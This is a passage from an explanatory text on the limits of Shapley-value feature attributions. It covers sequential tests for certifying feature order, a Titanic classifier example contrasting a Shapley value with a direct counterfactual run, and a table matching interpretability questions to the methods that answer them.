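KernelSHAP uses every evaluation for all the features, so discarding draws would be wasteful. Goldwasser and Hooker instead use a sequential test for it that remains valid however often one checks the results. This test is more conservative, and on most of their data sets it could not certify the order of the top five features for every input within its budget.

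No such method can separate an exact tie, such as the one between two identical columns under conditional replacement. A certified order is also only the order of the exact contributions for one background, so different replacement values can reverse it even without sampling error.

### Which questions need a direct test

For the woman in third class on the Titanic, the classifier that returns the survival rate for her sex and ticket class gives a score of 45.9%, and the Shapley value of her ticket is −17.2 percentage points. Running the classifier once more with a first-class ticket raises her score to 97.2%, an increase of 51.3 points. The Shapley value doesn't give this increase because it compares third class with the mixture of classes on board and averages over whether her sex is known, while the increase is the difference between two tickets for the same woman.

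| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| How much of the gap between this score and the average belongs to each value, over all orders? | Shapley values, with the background stated |
| What would the score be if this value were different? | Change the value and run the model |
| Does the model respond to small changes in this feature? | Run the model on several nearby values |
| Which values are enough to guarantee the predicted class? | Search for a sufficient set |
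| Would the model be less accurate without this feature? | Retrain without it and compare the accuracy on new data |

Kumar and colleagues also list questions about the data and its use as well as the model: whether someone made an error in preparing a feature, whether the model relies on an accident of the training data, and whether it is inappropriately biased. A surprising contribution, such as that of "crew" in the naive Bayes model, can be a good reason to investigate any of these. But showing that the model is wrong about the crew requires their actual survival rates, because the contribution would look the same if crewmen really had died that often.
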